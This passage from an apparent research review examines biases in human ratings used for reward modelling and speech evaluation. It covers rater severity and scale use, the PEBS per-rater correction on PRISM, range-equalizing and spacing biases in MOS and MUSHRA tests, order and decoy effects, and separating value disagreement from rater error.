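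Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, tried to separate raters from items in ratings of language model output. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of news articles for OpenAI, on four criteria and a scale from 1 to 7. The summaries came from 19 sources, which included various models, human writers, and the first three sentences of the article. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used a model from exam marking, the many-facet Rasch model. It gives the log odds that a rater chooses score k rather than k − 1:

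log odds = quality of the summary − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − threshold for this step

Each rater has separate thresholds, so the model can also represent people who avoid the ends of the scale. Three of the 15 raters were consistently lenient and three tended to be severe. One of the severe raters also kept mostly to the middle scores.

T5, which had learned from examples without human feedback, had the highest raw mean of the language models. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback came first, ahead of T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw scores can lead developers to choose the wrong system, but the new ranking is doubtful. They fitted the statistical model separately for each source of summaries because they couldn't estimate one for all the sources at once. Each fit has its own arbitrary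 zero point, which may explain part of the change in ranking. Most raters also scored all 19 summaries of each article they received, so much of the difference in severity should already have balanced out in the raw means. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe the study as a proof of concept.

### What a comparison removes

If a rater has slope a and offset Δ, the difference between that rater's scores for two items is

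difference in ratings = a × (difference in quality) + difference in noise

The offset cancels out of the margin, and as long as the slope a is positive, it changes the size of the margin but not which item is ahead. Suppose two responses have true qualities of 70 and 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. A harsh rater might give them 55 and 45, and one who stays near the middle might give them 58 and 54. Both raters prefer the first response, so they produce the same preference label.

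PRISM records how differently people respond to the same models. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study that uses the data, PRISM participants wrote a prompt and rated up to four responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The interface hid the underlying score of 1 to 100. Turning one person's ratings into comparisons between responses removes that person's offset, which is their tendency to rate everything higher or lower than other people do.

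Slope can matter again if developers ignore small margins. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), which introduced the data, recommends counting two responses as tied if their scores are within about 5 to 10 points of each other. With a threshold of 5, the harsh rater's 10-point margin counts as a preference, but the 4-point margin of the rater who stays near the middle counts as a tie. People who use little of the scale would then have less influence on the reward model, however sure they are. A rater's slope can also change between tests, since raters tend to spread their scores over the whole scale regardless of how much the responses vary in quality.

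When raters choose directly, without giving scores, what matters is the slope relative to the noise. Someone whose scores are twice as spread out, and whose slips are twice as large, makes exactly the same choices as before. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) puts this ratio into the Bradley-Terry model as a scale s for each rater:

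P(A preferred to B) = σ(s × (r(A) − r(B)))

When the gap between two responses is 1, a rater with an s of 3 picks the better one 95% of the time, and a rater with an s of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. Pooling treats both raters alike, so if one pair with a gap of 1 goes only to the first kind of rater and another such pair goes only to the second, the fitted gaps are 3 and 0.5. The order within each pair is right, but later training will reward one improvement six times as much as the other, equal one. Liu and colleagues point out that one number per rater is still a simplification, since people may judge some subjects more reliably than others.

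*Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) presents a dataset of clinicians' judgements on mental healthcare questions. It turns their ratings into preferences with an extended Bradley-Terry model, which gives each clinician a slope for how sharply they separate the options and an offset for how readily they break ties. The model uses these terms to estimate the options' scores but leaves them out of the final preference probabilities.

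Offset and slope have their full effect again when developers combine ratings from different people. If they make a preference label from the harsh rater's 2.7 and the lenient rater's 3.5, the label is wrong. Training a reward model to predict ratings rather than choices can cause the same problem less visibly, because responses that happened to get lenient raters receive higher targets.

In 40 cases in PRISM, at least two participants rated exactly the same response to the same prompt, and their highest and lowest scores were 35 points apart on average. Eight people's scores for the reply "Hello! How can I assist you today?" ranged from 21 to 100. They probably didn't disagree that much about how good the greeting was. When one person rated two identical replies, usually on the same screen, the scores differed by 6 points on average.

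The overall ranking of PRISM's 21 models was the same whether its creators used raw scores or first adjusted for each participant's average and spread. The interface picked models at random for each prompt, so both harsh and lenient participants rated every model. With 1,500 participants, the differences in harshness largely averaged out.

The adjustment may remove real differences in how well the models serve people. The paper describes an optimist, who rates responses highly in every conversation, and a pessimist, who rates them all poorly. The pessimist may simply use lower numbers, or may belong to a community that the models serve badly. In the second case, the low scores are accurate and adjusting them hides the problem. The paper notes that PRISM's data can't separate these explanations, because participants mostly rated answers to their own questions.

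### Correcting a reward model for each rater

The most detailed study of rater offset and slope in reward modelling is by Raj (2026), in *PEBS*. The name stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. Raj first trained an ordinary reward model, based on the language model Qwen2.5-7B, on preference pairs pooled from PRISM's participants. The method leaves this model unchanged and translates its reward r into a predicted score for each rater j:

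predicted score = α_j × r + β_j

Here α_j is the rater's slope and β_j the offset. Raj estimates both from scores that the rater has already given. A line fitted to only a few scores is unreliable, so the method moves each estimate towards the average over all raters:

final slope = ω × (rater's own slope) + (1 − ω) × (average slope)

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

τ² is the estimated variance of the true slopes across raters, and V is the uncertainty of this rater's own estimate. (This τ has nothing to do with the penalty strength in reinforcement learning.) The offsets get the same treatment with their own τ² and V.

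For offsets on PRISM, τ² is about 116, and the variance of individual scores around the prediction is about 552. With six ratings, V is 552/6 = 92, so ω is 0.56. If those six scores average 10 points below what the population line predicts, the estimate is that the rater is 5.6 points harsh. With 144 ratings, the most anyone gave, ω is 0.97, and the estimate depends almost entirely on the rater's own record.

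Raj tested the predictions on 1,394 raters, each time holding out a fifth of a rater's scores. The table shows the root-mean-square error in points.

| Method | Error | Change from one line for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model without calibration | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 | – |
| Separate line for each rater | 23.73 | −7.0% |
| Separate lines moved towards the average (PEBS) | 23.33 | −8.6% |

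An error of 23 points out of 100 is still large, so most of the variation in people's scores has other causes. The reward model picked the response that the rater preferred in 68.34% of pairs, both before and after the correction. This share couldn't change, because multiplying two rewards by the same positive slope and adding the same offset to both can't reverse their order. (One rater's final slope was slightly negative, but this didn't affect the result.) This kind of correction therefore can't improve a reward model's results on benchmarks that only test which response scores higher.

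Most of the improvement came from the offsets. Correcting only those reduced the error by 7.46%, and correcting the slopes as well added about one percentage point. When Raj shuffled the rewards so that they no longer carried any information about the responses, the gain from the offsets remained. Only the gain from the slopes depended on what the reward model had learned. The offset correction works mostly because someone who has given low scores so far will probably give another, whatever the response. A rater's offset therefore helps to predict their ratings, but it cancels out when they compare two responses.

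The correction improved the Bradley-Terry loss on held-out pairs by 5.7% on average, but it made almost no difference for the typical pair. Raj attributes the gain to a minority of raters with unusual offsets. However, the loss depends on the difference between two scores from the same rater, so the offset β_j cancels and the improvement must come from the slopes. Raj also found almost no correlation between offsets and slopes, so there is little reason to expect raters with unusual offsets to have unusual slopes too.

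The offsets would matter a great deal if developers compared scores from different people. The offsets of PRISM's raters have a variance of 116, or a standard deviation of nearly 11 points. If they follow a bell curve, a response that is truly 5 points better would lose about 37% of such comparisons because of offsets alone. Some of that spread may reflect harder questions or real dissatisfaction, as with PRISM's pessimist.

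This doubt applies less to a second dataset, PluriHarms. It contains 15,000 ratings of how harmful a text is, by 100 people on 150 prompts, which works out to one rating per person per prompt. Differences in the prompts therefore can't explain why some people give higher scores than others. The method reduced the error on PluriHarms by 9.66%, slightly more than on PRISM. Oddly, correcting only the offsets or only the slopes made the predictions worse.

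### How far the correction carries

The gain on PRISM shrinks under harder tests, to 7.55% when Raj predicted each rater's later scores from earlier ones and 5.88% when he held out whole conversations. On that last test, P-GenRM, a method that groups raters by learned prototypes, gained 8.13%. PEBS also made predictions worse for 28% of raters. Moving estimates towards the average helps most people with few ratings but misrepresents those who really are unusual, and Raj recommends checking separately how it affects minorities. With only about three ratings per person, PEBS did worse than using one line for everyone, but with five it did better.

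The method failed badly on some base models, though in a test that didn't involve individual raters. HelpSteer2, a public dataset for training reward models, gives each response five scores, for qualities such as coherence and verbosity, but doesn't identify the raters. Raj treated the five qualities as if they were five raters. With reward models trained to predict coherence, the method cut the error by 42% on Phi-3-medium-14B but increased it by 171% on Llama-3-8B and 110% on Yi-1.5-34B. The two failing models gave nearly the same score to every response, which leaves little information for fitting a slope. These failures are a reason for caution about which reward models the method can work with, but they are little evidence about how people use scales. On actual raters, in PRISM and PluriHarms, the method reduced the error with all three reward models that Raj tried.

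It is less clear whether any of this improves the final language model. In theory, adding the same offset to the rewards for every response to a prompt doesn't change the result of reinforcement learning, and multiplying the rewards by a slope is equivalent to changing the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Practical algorithms can be more sensitive to these changes because some rescale rewards across a whole batch of prompts. In one of Raj's experiments, training collapsed with the uncorrected reward as the model moved further from its starting point, but not with the corrected reward.

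Raj also used the corrected rewards to relabel preference pairs, then trained new models on those pairs with DPO. Accuracy on pairs from unseen participants rose by 8.8 percentage points for one model and 12.9 for another. But the correction hardly ever changes which response the reward model scores higher for a given rater. Much of this gain may therefore come from replacing noisy human labels with the reward model's more consistent ones, which developers could do without correcting for raters.

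Developers can't reliably infer a rater's offset and slope from demographic information. Raj tested age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English. Only the link between gender and offset was statistically significant, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in offsets. To correct for how someone uses the scale, developers need that person's own earlier ratings and an identifier that links them.

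## Scores that depend on what else is in the test

Correcting for a rater's offset and slope assumes that the rater always uses the scale the same way, but the rater may use it differently in another test. A synthetic voice that gets a 4 among mediocre voices may get a 3 among excellent ones. The shift affects the whole panel, so adding raters doesn't reduce it and comparing them doesn't reveal it. To measure it, experimenters have to put the same items into different tests.

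### Retesting the best speech systems

In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi did this with the BVCC clips. In the original test, each of 304 listeners heard one clip from every one of 187 systems. For the new tests, they kept the 93 systems with the highest original scores, then the best 46, 23 and 11. They recruited 200 new listeners. Each could take part only once and heard about the same number of clips, so listeners in the smallest test heard 16 clips from each system. Five of the 11 "systems" in that test were recordings of real people.

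The last two columns of the table cover only the 11 systems that appeared in every test, which form 55 pairs.

| Systems in the test | Largest drop in MOS from the original test | Significant differences among the top 11 | Rank correlation with the original test, top 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 187 (original) | – | 2 | – |
| 93 | 1.05 | 11 | 0.83 |
| 46 | 1.11 | 17 | 0.68 |
| 23 | 0.89 | 25 | 0.63 |
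| 11 | 1.28 | 25 | 0.31 |

In the original test, nobody gave a 1 to any clip from the top 11 systems, but when listeners heard only those systems, they gave many 1s. This is range-equalizing bias, the tendency to spread ratings over the whole scale whatever range of quality is present. The systems at the bottom of each test lost the most points, while the best systems' scores hardly changed, and none gained more than 0.15 points.

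The system that fell by 1.28 points was an entry in the 2011 Blizzard Challenge, a speech synthesis competition. It ranked last among the 23 systems and again among the 11. Its original score may have been partly luck, since choosing systems by their measured scores favours those that scored high by chance, and these tend to score lower in any retest.

Listeners only partly spread their ratings to fill the scale. If they had done so fully, the ratings would have covered it evenly, but listeners still gave high scores more often than low ones. They hadn't heard the poor systems, so they must already have had some idea of what good speech sounds like.

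Using more of the scale also separates systems that score close together in a wider test. The test of 93 systems found 11 significant differences among the top 11 systems with only 128 ratings per system, compared with 304 in the original test, so extra data can't explain the increase. The 25 significant differences in the smallest test are less certain, because only 24 listeners supplied its 384 ratings per system and the significance test treats 16 ratings from one person as if they came from 16 people.

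The rank correlation between the two tests was only 0.31, mostly because the original ranking meant little among the top systems. The two pairs that differed significantly in the original test kept their order, and all the systems that changed places had been too close to separate.

Adding better systems has a different effect from removing worse ones. In *Back to the Future* (2022), Le Maguer, King and Harte retested the best representative of each older technology from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge alongside four modern systems. The older systems kept their order but scored a full point lower. According to Cooper and Yamagishi, a significant difference between two of them also disappeared, because the modern systems took up the top of the scale and the older systems' scores moved closer together. ADAPT's *New Research Reassesses the Evaluation of Speech Synthesis Technology* (2023), a summary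 of the team's later work, reports four experiments in which scores changed in response to both better and worse systems in the test.

The same thing may happen unintentionally as technology improves. Tacotron 2, a speech synthesis system, had a MOS of 4.53 in the 2018 paper that introduced it, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. The three tests used different listeners, sentences and training data, so Cooper and Yamagishi don't treat the numbers as comparable. But range-equalizing bias would produce a fall like this if each new study compared Tacotron 2 with stronger systems.

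### What anchors hold in place

In MUSHRA, the hidden original and two anchor items stabilize the rating scale. The low anchor is the same passage with frequencies above 3.5 kHz filtered out, which makes it sound like an old telephone line. The middle anchor keeps frequencies up to 7 kHz. According to the ITU standard's instructions to listeners, the original is among the items, so at least one item must get 100, but the worst item need not go in the "bad" category.

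Listeners can switch between all the versions, and the ITU recommends including no more than 12. The fixed items also help identify unreliable raters. The standard excludes anyone who scores the hidden original below 90 on more than 15% of the passages, or who scores the middle anchor above 90 that often.

These items give the scale a familiar top and bottom, but they don't determine the scores in between. The ITU acknowledges that raters score each item by comparing it with the other items as well as with the original. It also warns experimenters not to use additional anchors to convert scores from one test to another.

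*Is a Multi-Slider Interface Layout Responsible for a Stimulus Spacing Bias* (Zielinski, 2015) measured how far scores in the middle of the scale can shift. Zielinski made two sets of 11 recordings from one jazz-rock excerpt by filtering out different amounts of the high frequencies. One set consisted mostly of good versions and the other mostly of poor ones. Both included the original and the two standard anchors. After screening, 99 listeners remained, each of whom had heard only one set.

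The original and the low anchor scored about the same in both sets, but the middle anchor scored 27.3 points higher among the poor versions than among the good ones. A category such as "fair" covers 20 points, so the same recording's score shifted by more than the width of a category.

Zielinski attributes the shift to stimulus spacing bias, a tendency to space scores evenly. If the spacing were completely even, the middle anchor would score 20 among the good versions, where it is better than two of the other ten recordings, and 70 among the poor versions, where it is better than seven. The observed shift of 27.3 points is a little over half of that 50-point difference. The listeners were beginners, and the experienced listeners that the standard recommends might have shifted less.

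MUSHRA's row of sliders seemed a possible cause of the shift, since people may dislike leaving several sliders bunched together. To test this, Zielinski gave half the listeners a single slider that applied to whichever recording they had selected. Their scores shifted about as much. In earlier experiments, Zielinski, Hardisty and colleagues (2007) had found discrepancies of up to 22% of the scale in MUSHRA tests, which they attributed to spacing and range-equalizing biases. With other influences included, such as listeners' expectations and the appearance of the equipment, errors can reach 40% of the scale.

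An anchor works only to the extent that raters adjust to it. Schinkel-Bielefeld and Leschanowsky (2015), in *How Much Is the Use of a Rating Scale by a Listener*, changed the quality of the anchor and found that listeners shifted their scale by up to 60% of the change. Making the anchor 10 points worse could therefore move the other scores by as much as 6 points. Expert listeners partly keep their own stable scale when the anchor changes. Even so, the researchers conclude that results from two tests are hard to compare if their anchors differ by 5 points.

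Labeling points along the scale with words doesn't stop scores from depending on the other items either. Balyka and Zielinski tested more than 120 beginners on scales with and without labels, and found that an uneven mix of quality distorted the scale more than the labels did. In *On Some Biases Encountered in Modern Audio Quality Listening Tests (Part 2)*, Zielinski (2016) therefore advises researchers not to interpret a score by the word printed next to it. PRISM's participants had no anchor items, only words at the two ends of their slider.

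### What a comparison cancels

The effects so far change how raters convert quality into numbers. For one rater in test t, we can write this as

rating = g_t(quality)

where g_t is a function that may stretch, squeeze or shift the scale. As long as g_t gives better items higher ratings, two items in the same test stay in the right order. Suppose two systems have qualities of 4.0 and 3.8. A wide test might give them 4.0 and 3.8, and a narrow test 3.4 and 2.7. The better system is ahead in both, so both tests yield the same preference label. But if a developer compares the better system's score from the narrow test with the other's score from the wide test, 3.4 loses to 3.8 and the label is wrong.

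A side-by-side comparison avoids the problem because it needs no numerical scale. It also lets people notice small differences. Cooper and Yamagishi describe it as the extreme case of narrowing a test.

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Preferences*, used this property to train reward models for speech on several listening tests at once. They took five public datasets, including BVCC, and paired clips only within a dataset. Some pairs shared the same words, some shared a speaker or system, and the rest shared none of these. In each of the 55,333 training pairs, they labeled the clip with the higher MOS "chosen" and the other "rejected". They used a sixth dataset only for testing.

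They then trained two versions of a model that gives each clip a single score, one using the Bradley-Terry loss on the pairs and the other learning to predict the MOS. The Bradley-Terry version scored the chosen clip higher in 80.04% of test pairs, and the MOS version did so in 75.83%. On the sixth dataset, the figures were 77.73% and 72.23%.

One would expect this if a score of 3.5 means different things in different datasets, because a model that predicts MOS has to fit all of those meanings at once. But the comparison favours the Bradley-Terry version, because it was trained to order pairs and the test measures how well a model does that.

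Converting scores to pairs discards the size of the difference. A clip with a MOS of 4.5 gets the same label against a clip with 4.4 as against one with 1.5. All the models did badly on pairs with small differences, though some of these labels are probably wrong. Each clip in BVCC has eight ratings, so if each clip's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, the difference between two clips' means has a standard error of 0.4. When the measured difference is 0.1, the chance that the higher-rated clip is really better is about 60%.

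Cao and colleagues later put the size of the difference back into the training of another kind of model, which writes an assessment of both clips before scoring them. Its accuracy on very similar clips rose by more than three percentage points. But the size of a difference depends on the range of quality in the test, so using it also brings back some of the context that the conversion had removed.

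### Ties, "much better" and newer models

If developers derive preference labels from ratings and count small differences as ties, the number of ties depends on what else is in the test. The two systems in the example above are 0.2 apart in the wide test and 0.7 apart in the narrow one. If differences below 0.5 count as ties, the systems tie only in the wide test, even though neither system has changed.

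The same problem can arise when raters choose directly and then grade their choice, for instance as "slightly better" or "much better". A rater who has just seen a series of nearly identical pairs may grade a moderately better response as "much better", while one who has seen some terrible responses may grade it as "slightly better". If developers use the grades to decide how far apart two rewards should be, the rewards will partly reflect which pairs the raters happened to see.

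This will probably matter more over time for developers who collect labels in batches. As models improve, the two responses in a pair may become closer in quality. If raters keep using "much better" for about the same share of pairs, the label will come to mean a smaller difference, and a reward model trained on all the batches would treat a small recent improvement like a large early one. This is an inference from listening tests, and there seem to be no experiments in which annotators grade the same pairs in early and late batches. Including some fixed pairs in every batch would show whether the grades drift, much as anchor items do in MUSHRA.

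A side-by-side choice keeps the other items out of each judgement, but they can still affect the fitted reward when developers pool the choices. If listeners in Zielinski's experiment had spaced their scores completely equally, the middle anchor would have scored 20 or 70, the percentage of other recordings it beat in each case. A reward fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by the average of such percentages, known as the Borda count. If all raters agree on the order, changing the other responses doesn't change how the rest rank, just as the recordings would keep their order. If raters disagree, it can change which response wins, as removing green did in the three-colour example.

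### Which response comes first

A comparison also introduces an influence that a single rating doesn't have, the order of the two items. We can add it to the Bradley-Terry model as a bonus b for the response in second place:

P(second preferred to first) = σ(r(second) − r(first) + b)

With b = 1, the second of two equally good responses wins 73% of the time. If the newer model's responses were always shown second, the labels would add this bonus to each one. Random ordering prevents that but slightly weakens the labels. Suppose response A is 0.85 ahead. It wins 86% of the time when shown second and 46% when shown first, for an average of 66%, so the fitted gap shrinks to 0.68. With a smaller bonus of 0.2, the fitted gap would be 0.84, close to the true 0.85.

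The size of the bonus is uncertain when people judge model responses. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, found a bonus in an experiment with 100 prompts from PRISM and two responses to each. They randomly assigned people to read the responses or hear them in a synthetic voice. In both groups the responses appeared one after the other, in an order balanced across raters. Each person rated the two responses on a slider like PRISM's, then chose one or declared a tie. The analysis covers 94 people, with about nine ratings per response in each group.

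Raters scored the second response about 2.6 points higher than the first (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 4.7). The effect didn't differ significantly between readers and listeners. A shift of this size can reverse the ranking of two responses only when their scores are close, and readers who picked a winner scored it 42 points higher on average.

In the data that *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) examines, people chose the second response almost exactly half the time when the order was random. All three language models that judged the same responses favoured the second one, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked it more than 60% of the time.

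Timing may explain why the two results for people differ. Broukhim and colleagues regard the order effect as a general problem with showing responses one after the other, and note that text responses often appear side by side. An even split also doesn't prove that individual raters are unbiased. If half the raters lean towards the first response and half towards the second, the total is still 50%, but the labels for close pairs depend on who saw them and in which order.

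Separating these cases requires showing the same person the same pair in both orders, and people may remember their first answer. For this reason, *FiRE* (2026), which presents a method for evaluating translations, tested order effects only in language models. Researchers can partly avoid the problem by showing each order to different people, as Broukhim and colleagues did, but this measures the average bonus rather than each rater's habits.

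### The same words, read or heard

Broukhim and colleagues designed their experiment mainly to test whether preferences collected for text also apply to speech. For each prompt, they compared the response that readers rated higher on average with the one that listeners did. The two groups agreed on 53 out of 100 prompts, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. They agreed more often when both groups had a clear favourite.

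The 47 disagreements can't all be attributed to hearing the words, because two panels of nine readers would also disagree on some close pairs. The experiment had no second panel of readers, so how often that would happen is unknown. But chance doesn't explain all the disagreements either, because a statistical model of the ratings fit significantly better when the effect of speech could differ from prompt to prompt, even though speech didn't favour either response overall.

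The winner changed for 68% of the prompts that make sense only after the earlier part of the conversation, compared with 35% of the self-contained prompts. Readers and listeners both rated longer responses higher, but the effect was about 40% stronger among readers, who can see at a glance how long an answer is.

Listeners rated the responses about 7 points higher than the PRISM participants who had originally received them, while readers gave almost the same ratings as those participants. A uniform 7-point shift cancels out when one person compares two responses, but a change in which response they prefer does not. Developers who convert text preferences to audio to train a voice assistant may therefore be training it on the wrong preferred response for some prompts.

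Readers also rated winners and losers further apart than listeners did, by 41.7 points on average compared with 27.9. The medians were 34 and 20. Listeners may have needed a smaller difference to choose a winner, or may only have used less of the slider. Either way, a rule that treats differences below 20 points as ties would discard about half of listeners' preferences but fewer of readers'. PRISM suggests a threshold of 5 to 10 points, which would discard fewer preferences.

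The choice of voice also seemed to affect these differences. On a subset of 30 prompts, they averaged 29.3 points with the original voice, 36.7 with a much more expressive one, and 41.4 for text. The increase with the expressive voice narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. The expressive voice was also faster and came from different software, so its expressiveness may not be the cause.

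In another test, listeners heard the earlier conversation as well as the responses. Scores differed by an average of 29.1 points when the user and the assistant had separate voices and 16.5 when they shared one. Nearly half the raters in the shared-voice group hardly varied their scores, which may explain some of that contrast. Still, the responses sounded the same in both versions, so a tie threshold based on one version may not suit the other.

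### Ratings that disagree with choices

Ratings and direct comparisons may not measure the same thing. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), people rated individual responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open language model, on a scale from 1 to 7. In a separate task, they compared pairs of the same responses, with "equal" as an option. For 58% of 500 pairs, the preference implied by the ratings differed from the result of the direct comparison.

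The 58% includes more than reversed preferences. A pair also counts as inconsistent when its ratings are equal but the comparison has a winner, or when its ratings differ but the comparison is a tie. About 80% of the ratings were above 4, and many were 7. Two responses rated 7 are tied on the scale, but someone who sees them together may easily prefer one. As in the listening tests, a direct comparison reveals differences that a scale compresses. The inconsistent pairs were closer in quality than the consistent ones.

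Differences between people add to the figure, since people often disagree even when they make the same kind of judgement. Bansal and colleagues found that one person's choice agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, with half credit if only one side said "equal". They also found signs that people use different standards when they rate responses separately and when they choose between two. In some cases, people gave a higher rating to the response with more information but chose the more accurate one when they saw both.

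The format of an evaluation can affect which model seems better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5 and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of several responses from Alpaca. When people compared the results directly with a reference response, the model trained on comparisons improved on plain Alpaca by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When people rated the responses instead, the model trained on comparisons improved by 4 points and the one trained on ratings by 5. That difference is too small to establish a reversal, but the model trained on comparisons no longer had a clear advantage.

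### Changing the question or adding an option

Raters' answers also depend on the question they are asked. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare short sequences from a driving game. The vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. One sequence may collect more points while the other shows better decisions, so people's preferences depend on whether they judge points or decisions. Changing only the question moved answers significantly towards the intended standard in some settings but not all. Training people to apply a standard had a more consistent effect in the original game but didn't carry over to a new one.

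A single chatbot reply has no sequence of moves to judge, so the difference between points earned so far and good decisions matters less. The result therefore shows that wording can change preference labels, but not how much it changes them for chat responses. HH-RLHF is an extreme case because its raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, so the question determined what a good answer was. Smaller differences in wording may have smaller effects of the same kind. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that developers should treat preference labels as survey answers, which reflect both people's opinions and how they were asked.

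Adding a third response could also change which of the first two a person prefers. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) describes an experimental design from 1982 for studying this decoy effect. Some people choose between two comparable options, and others choose from the same two plus a decoy that is worse in every respect than one of them but not the other. The decoy tends to make the option that beats it more popular. Suppose one chatbot answer is short and accurate, and another is detailed but has a small mistake. A third answer with less detail and more mistakes than the second could make the second look better, even if nobody would choose the third.

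No published study seems to have tested this effect on people who label model responses. Showing raters only two responses at a time rules out a decoy on the same screen. But some developers save time by having raters rank several responses at once and then splitting the ranking into pairs. A ranking of four responses gives six pairs, and each pair's label may have been influenced by the other two responses. The reward model trains on each pair without the other two, which become part of the hidden context.

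## Telling value disagreement from ambiguity and error

Raters who disagree about a response may want different things from it, may have read the question differently, or may have made a mistake. Value disagreement is a stable difference in what people want, whether about the length of an answer or about religion or politics. Averaging hides some value disagreement, because groups of people differ in ways that random mistakes can't explain. How much of all disagreement is about values is much less certain, because the usual preference datasets don't include repeat ratings of the same question by the same person.

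### What the spread of ratings shows

Listening tests offer a simple way to measure disagreement. Under the SOS hypothesis, named after the standard deviation of opinion scores, the variance of an item's ratings on a five-point scale depends on their mean x:

variance = a × (−x² + 6x − 5)

The part in brackets is the largest variance possible at a given mean. It peaks at 4 when the mean is 3 and falls to 0 at means of 1 and 5. The parameter a is therefore the actual variance as a fraction of that maximum, from 0 for no disagreement to 1 for the most possible. When a is 0.25, ratings have a standard deviation of 1 at a mean of 3, but only 0.66 at a mean of 4.5.

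In *Systematic Analysis of Experiment Precision Measures and Methods for Experiments Comparison*, Nawała, Hoßfeld and colleagues (2022) fit this curve to the means and variances of all the items in a test to estimate a single value of *a*. They use *a* to compare the precision of tests, with 0 as the most precise, so a clip that divides listeners lowers a test's measured precision just as careless rating does. Differences in rater offset also raise *a*, even if all raters agree which clips are better. For reporting precision, Nawała and colleagues recommend another measure, the average rater inconsistency in the model of Li and colleagues, which first removes each rater's offset.

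A single value for the whole test can also hide a divisive item. Suppose a test has 20 items, all with a mean of 3. Nineteen have a variance of 0.8. On the last, half the panel gives a 1 and half gives a 5, for a variance of 4. Including that item raises the value of a only from 0.20 to 0.24.

Calculating the variance for each item would expose that one, but variance can't reliably reveal two camps. Here are two ways in which 30 raters might score an item:

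| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions spread evenly | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Two camps | 5 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Both panels have a mean of 3 and a variance of 2, half the maximum. The counts show that nobody in the second panel chose 3, which is a good reason to publish them. But they don't show whether the people who chose 1 or 2 would do so again next week.

### A divided population or a coin in every rater

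Suppose 80% of the preference labels for a pair of responses, A and B, favour A. The raters may be split, with 80% always preferring A and 20% always preferring B. Or every rater may be inconsistent, with an 80% chance of picking A each time.

| | Fixed split | Coin in every rater |
|---|---|---|
| Labels favouring A | 80% | 80% |
| Two different raters agree | 68% | 68% |
| A rater agrees with their own earlier label | 100% | 68% |

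In either population, two different raters both choose A with probability 0.8 × 0.8 and both choose B with probability 0.2 × 0.2, so they agree with probability 0.68. The fitted reward gap is also the same. Only the last row differs, and filling it in requires asking the same people again.

The difference affects what developers should do. If everyone wavers, a model that always produces A gives each user the response they would usually pick, but if opinions are fixed, it always gives a fifth of its users the response they like less.

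A few repeated judgments can separate these two extremes. When ten raters each judge the pair twice, all ten will repeat their first answer if the split is fixed. Wavering raters each have a 0.68 chance of repeating theirs, so all ten would do so only about 2% of the time (0.68^10).

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a general version of this result:

disagreement between two raters − disagreement of one rater with themselves = τ/2

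Here τ measures stable disagreement. It is the variance, across raters, of each rater's long-run average choice, where A counts as +1 and B as −1. It is unrelated to the τ in the reinforcement learning penalty. The left side is 32% − 0% for the fixed split, so τ is 0.64, and 32% − 32% for the coin, so τ is 0.

Most real populations probably show a mix of value disagreement and error. Suppose B gets 20% of the labels, and raters match their own earlier labels 82% of the time. These figures could come from a population in which 87.5% of raters favour A, 12.5% favour B, and everyone mistakenly picks the other response 10% of the time. Using B's share of the labels to estimate the size of the minority would then give 20% instead of 12.5%.

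Some raters may also have no preference but have to pick a response. If 60% of raters always prefer A and the other 40% guess, A again gets 80% of the labels. Repeating the question doesn't identify this case, because raters would match their earlier labels 80% of the time, and a mixture of firm and slightly careless raters could produce the same figure. Adding a "no preference" option reveals the guessers. Saravanan and colleagues show that developers need both the option and the repeats to estimate how far people lean towards A, how much they consistently disagree, and how many have no preference.

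The same paper simulates three kinds of pairs: ones with little stable disagreement, ones that divide raters, and ones about which many raters are indifferent. All three kinds had the same proportions of labels, so a rule that used only the labels identified a pair's kind about as accurately as guessing.

The theorem assumes that a rater's second answer doesn't depend on the first, except through that rater's views. People who remember their first answer may repeat it to seem consistent, which would make a guess look like a real preference. A long gap between the two judgements reduces this risk, though people can change their minds in the meantime.

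Response times may offer some of the missing information without repeats. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses a drift-diffusion model, in which people accumulate evidence for each option until they reach a threshold and choose, and they reach it faster when their preference is strong. Under this model, one can estimate the average preference of a varied group of anonymous raters from their choices and response times together, but not from choices alone. The proof requires all raters to have the same threshold, but a cautious person may have a higher one and so take longer than an impulsive person with the same preference.

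### Steady raters with different questions in mind

Raters who disagree consistently may be interpreting the instructions differently rather than disagreeing about values. Suppose the instructions ask which response is more helpful, and the prompt asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response lists things to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean thorough picks the long one, while a rater who takes it to mean quick to use picks the short one. Each would give the same label next week, so the repeat test would show a stable disagreement even if both raters would prefer the short answer for their own use.

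Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their τ captures any lasting difference between raters, including differences in grading standards and in how they interpret the task. For example, two people with identical values would consistently disagree about responses to a dangerous request if one followed HH-RLHF's instructions for judging helpfulness and the other followed its instructions for judging harmlessness.

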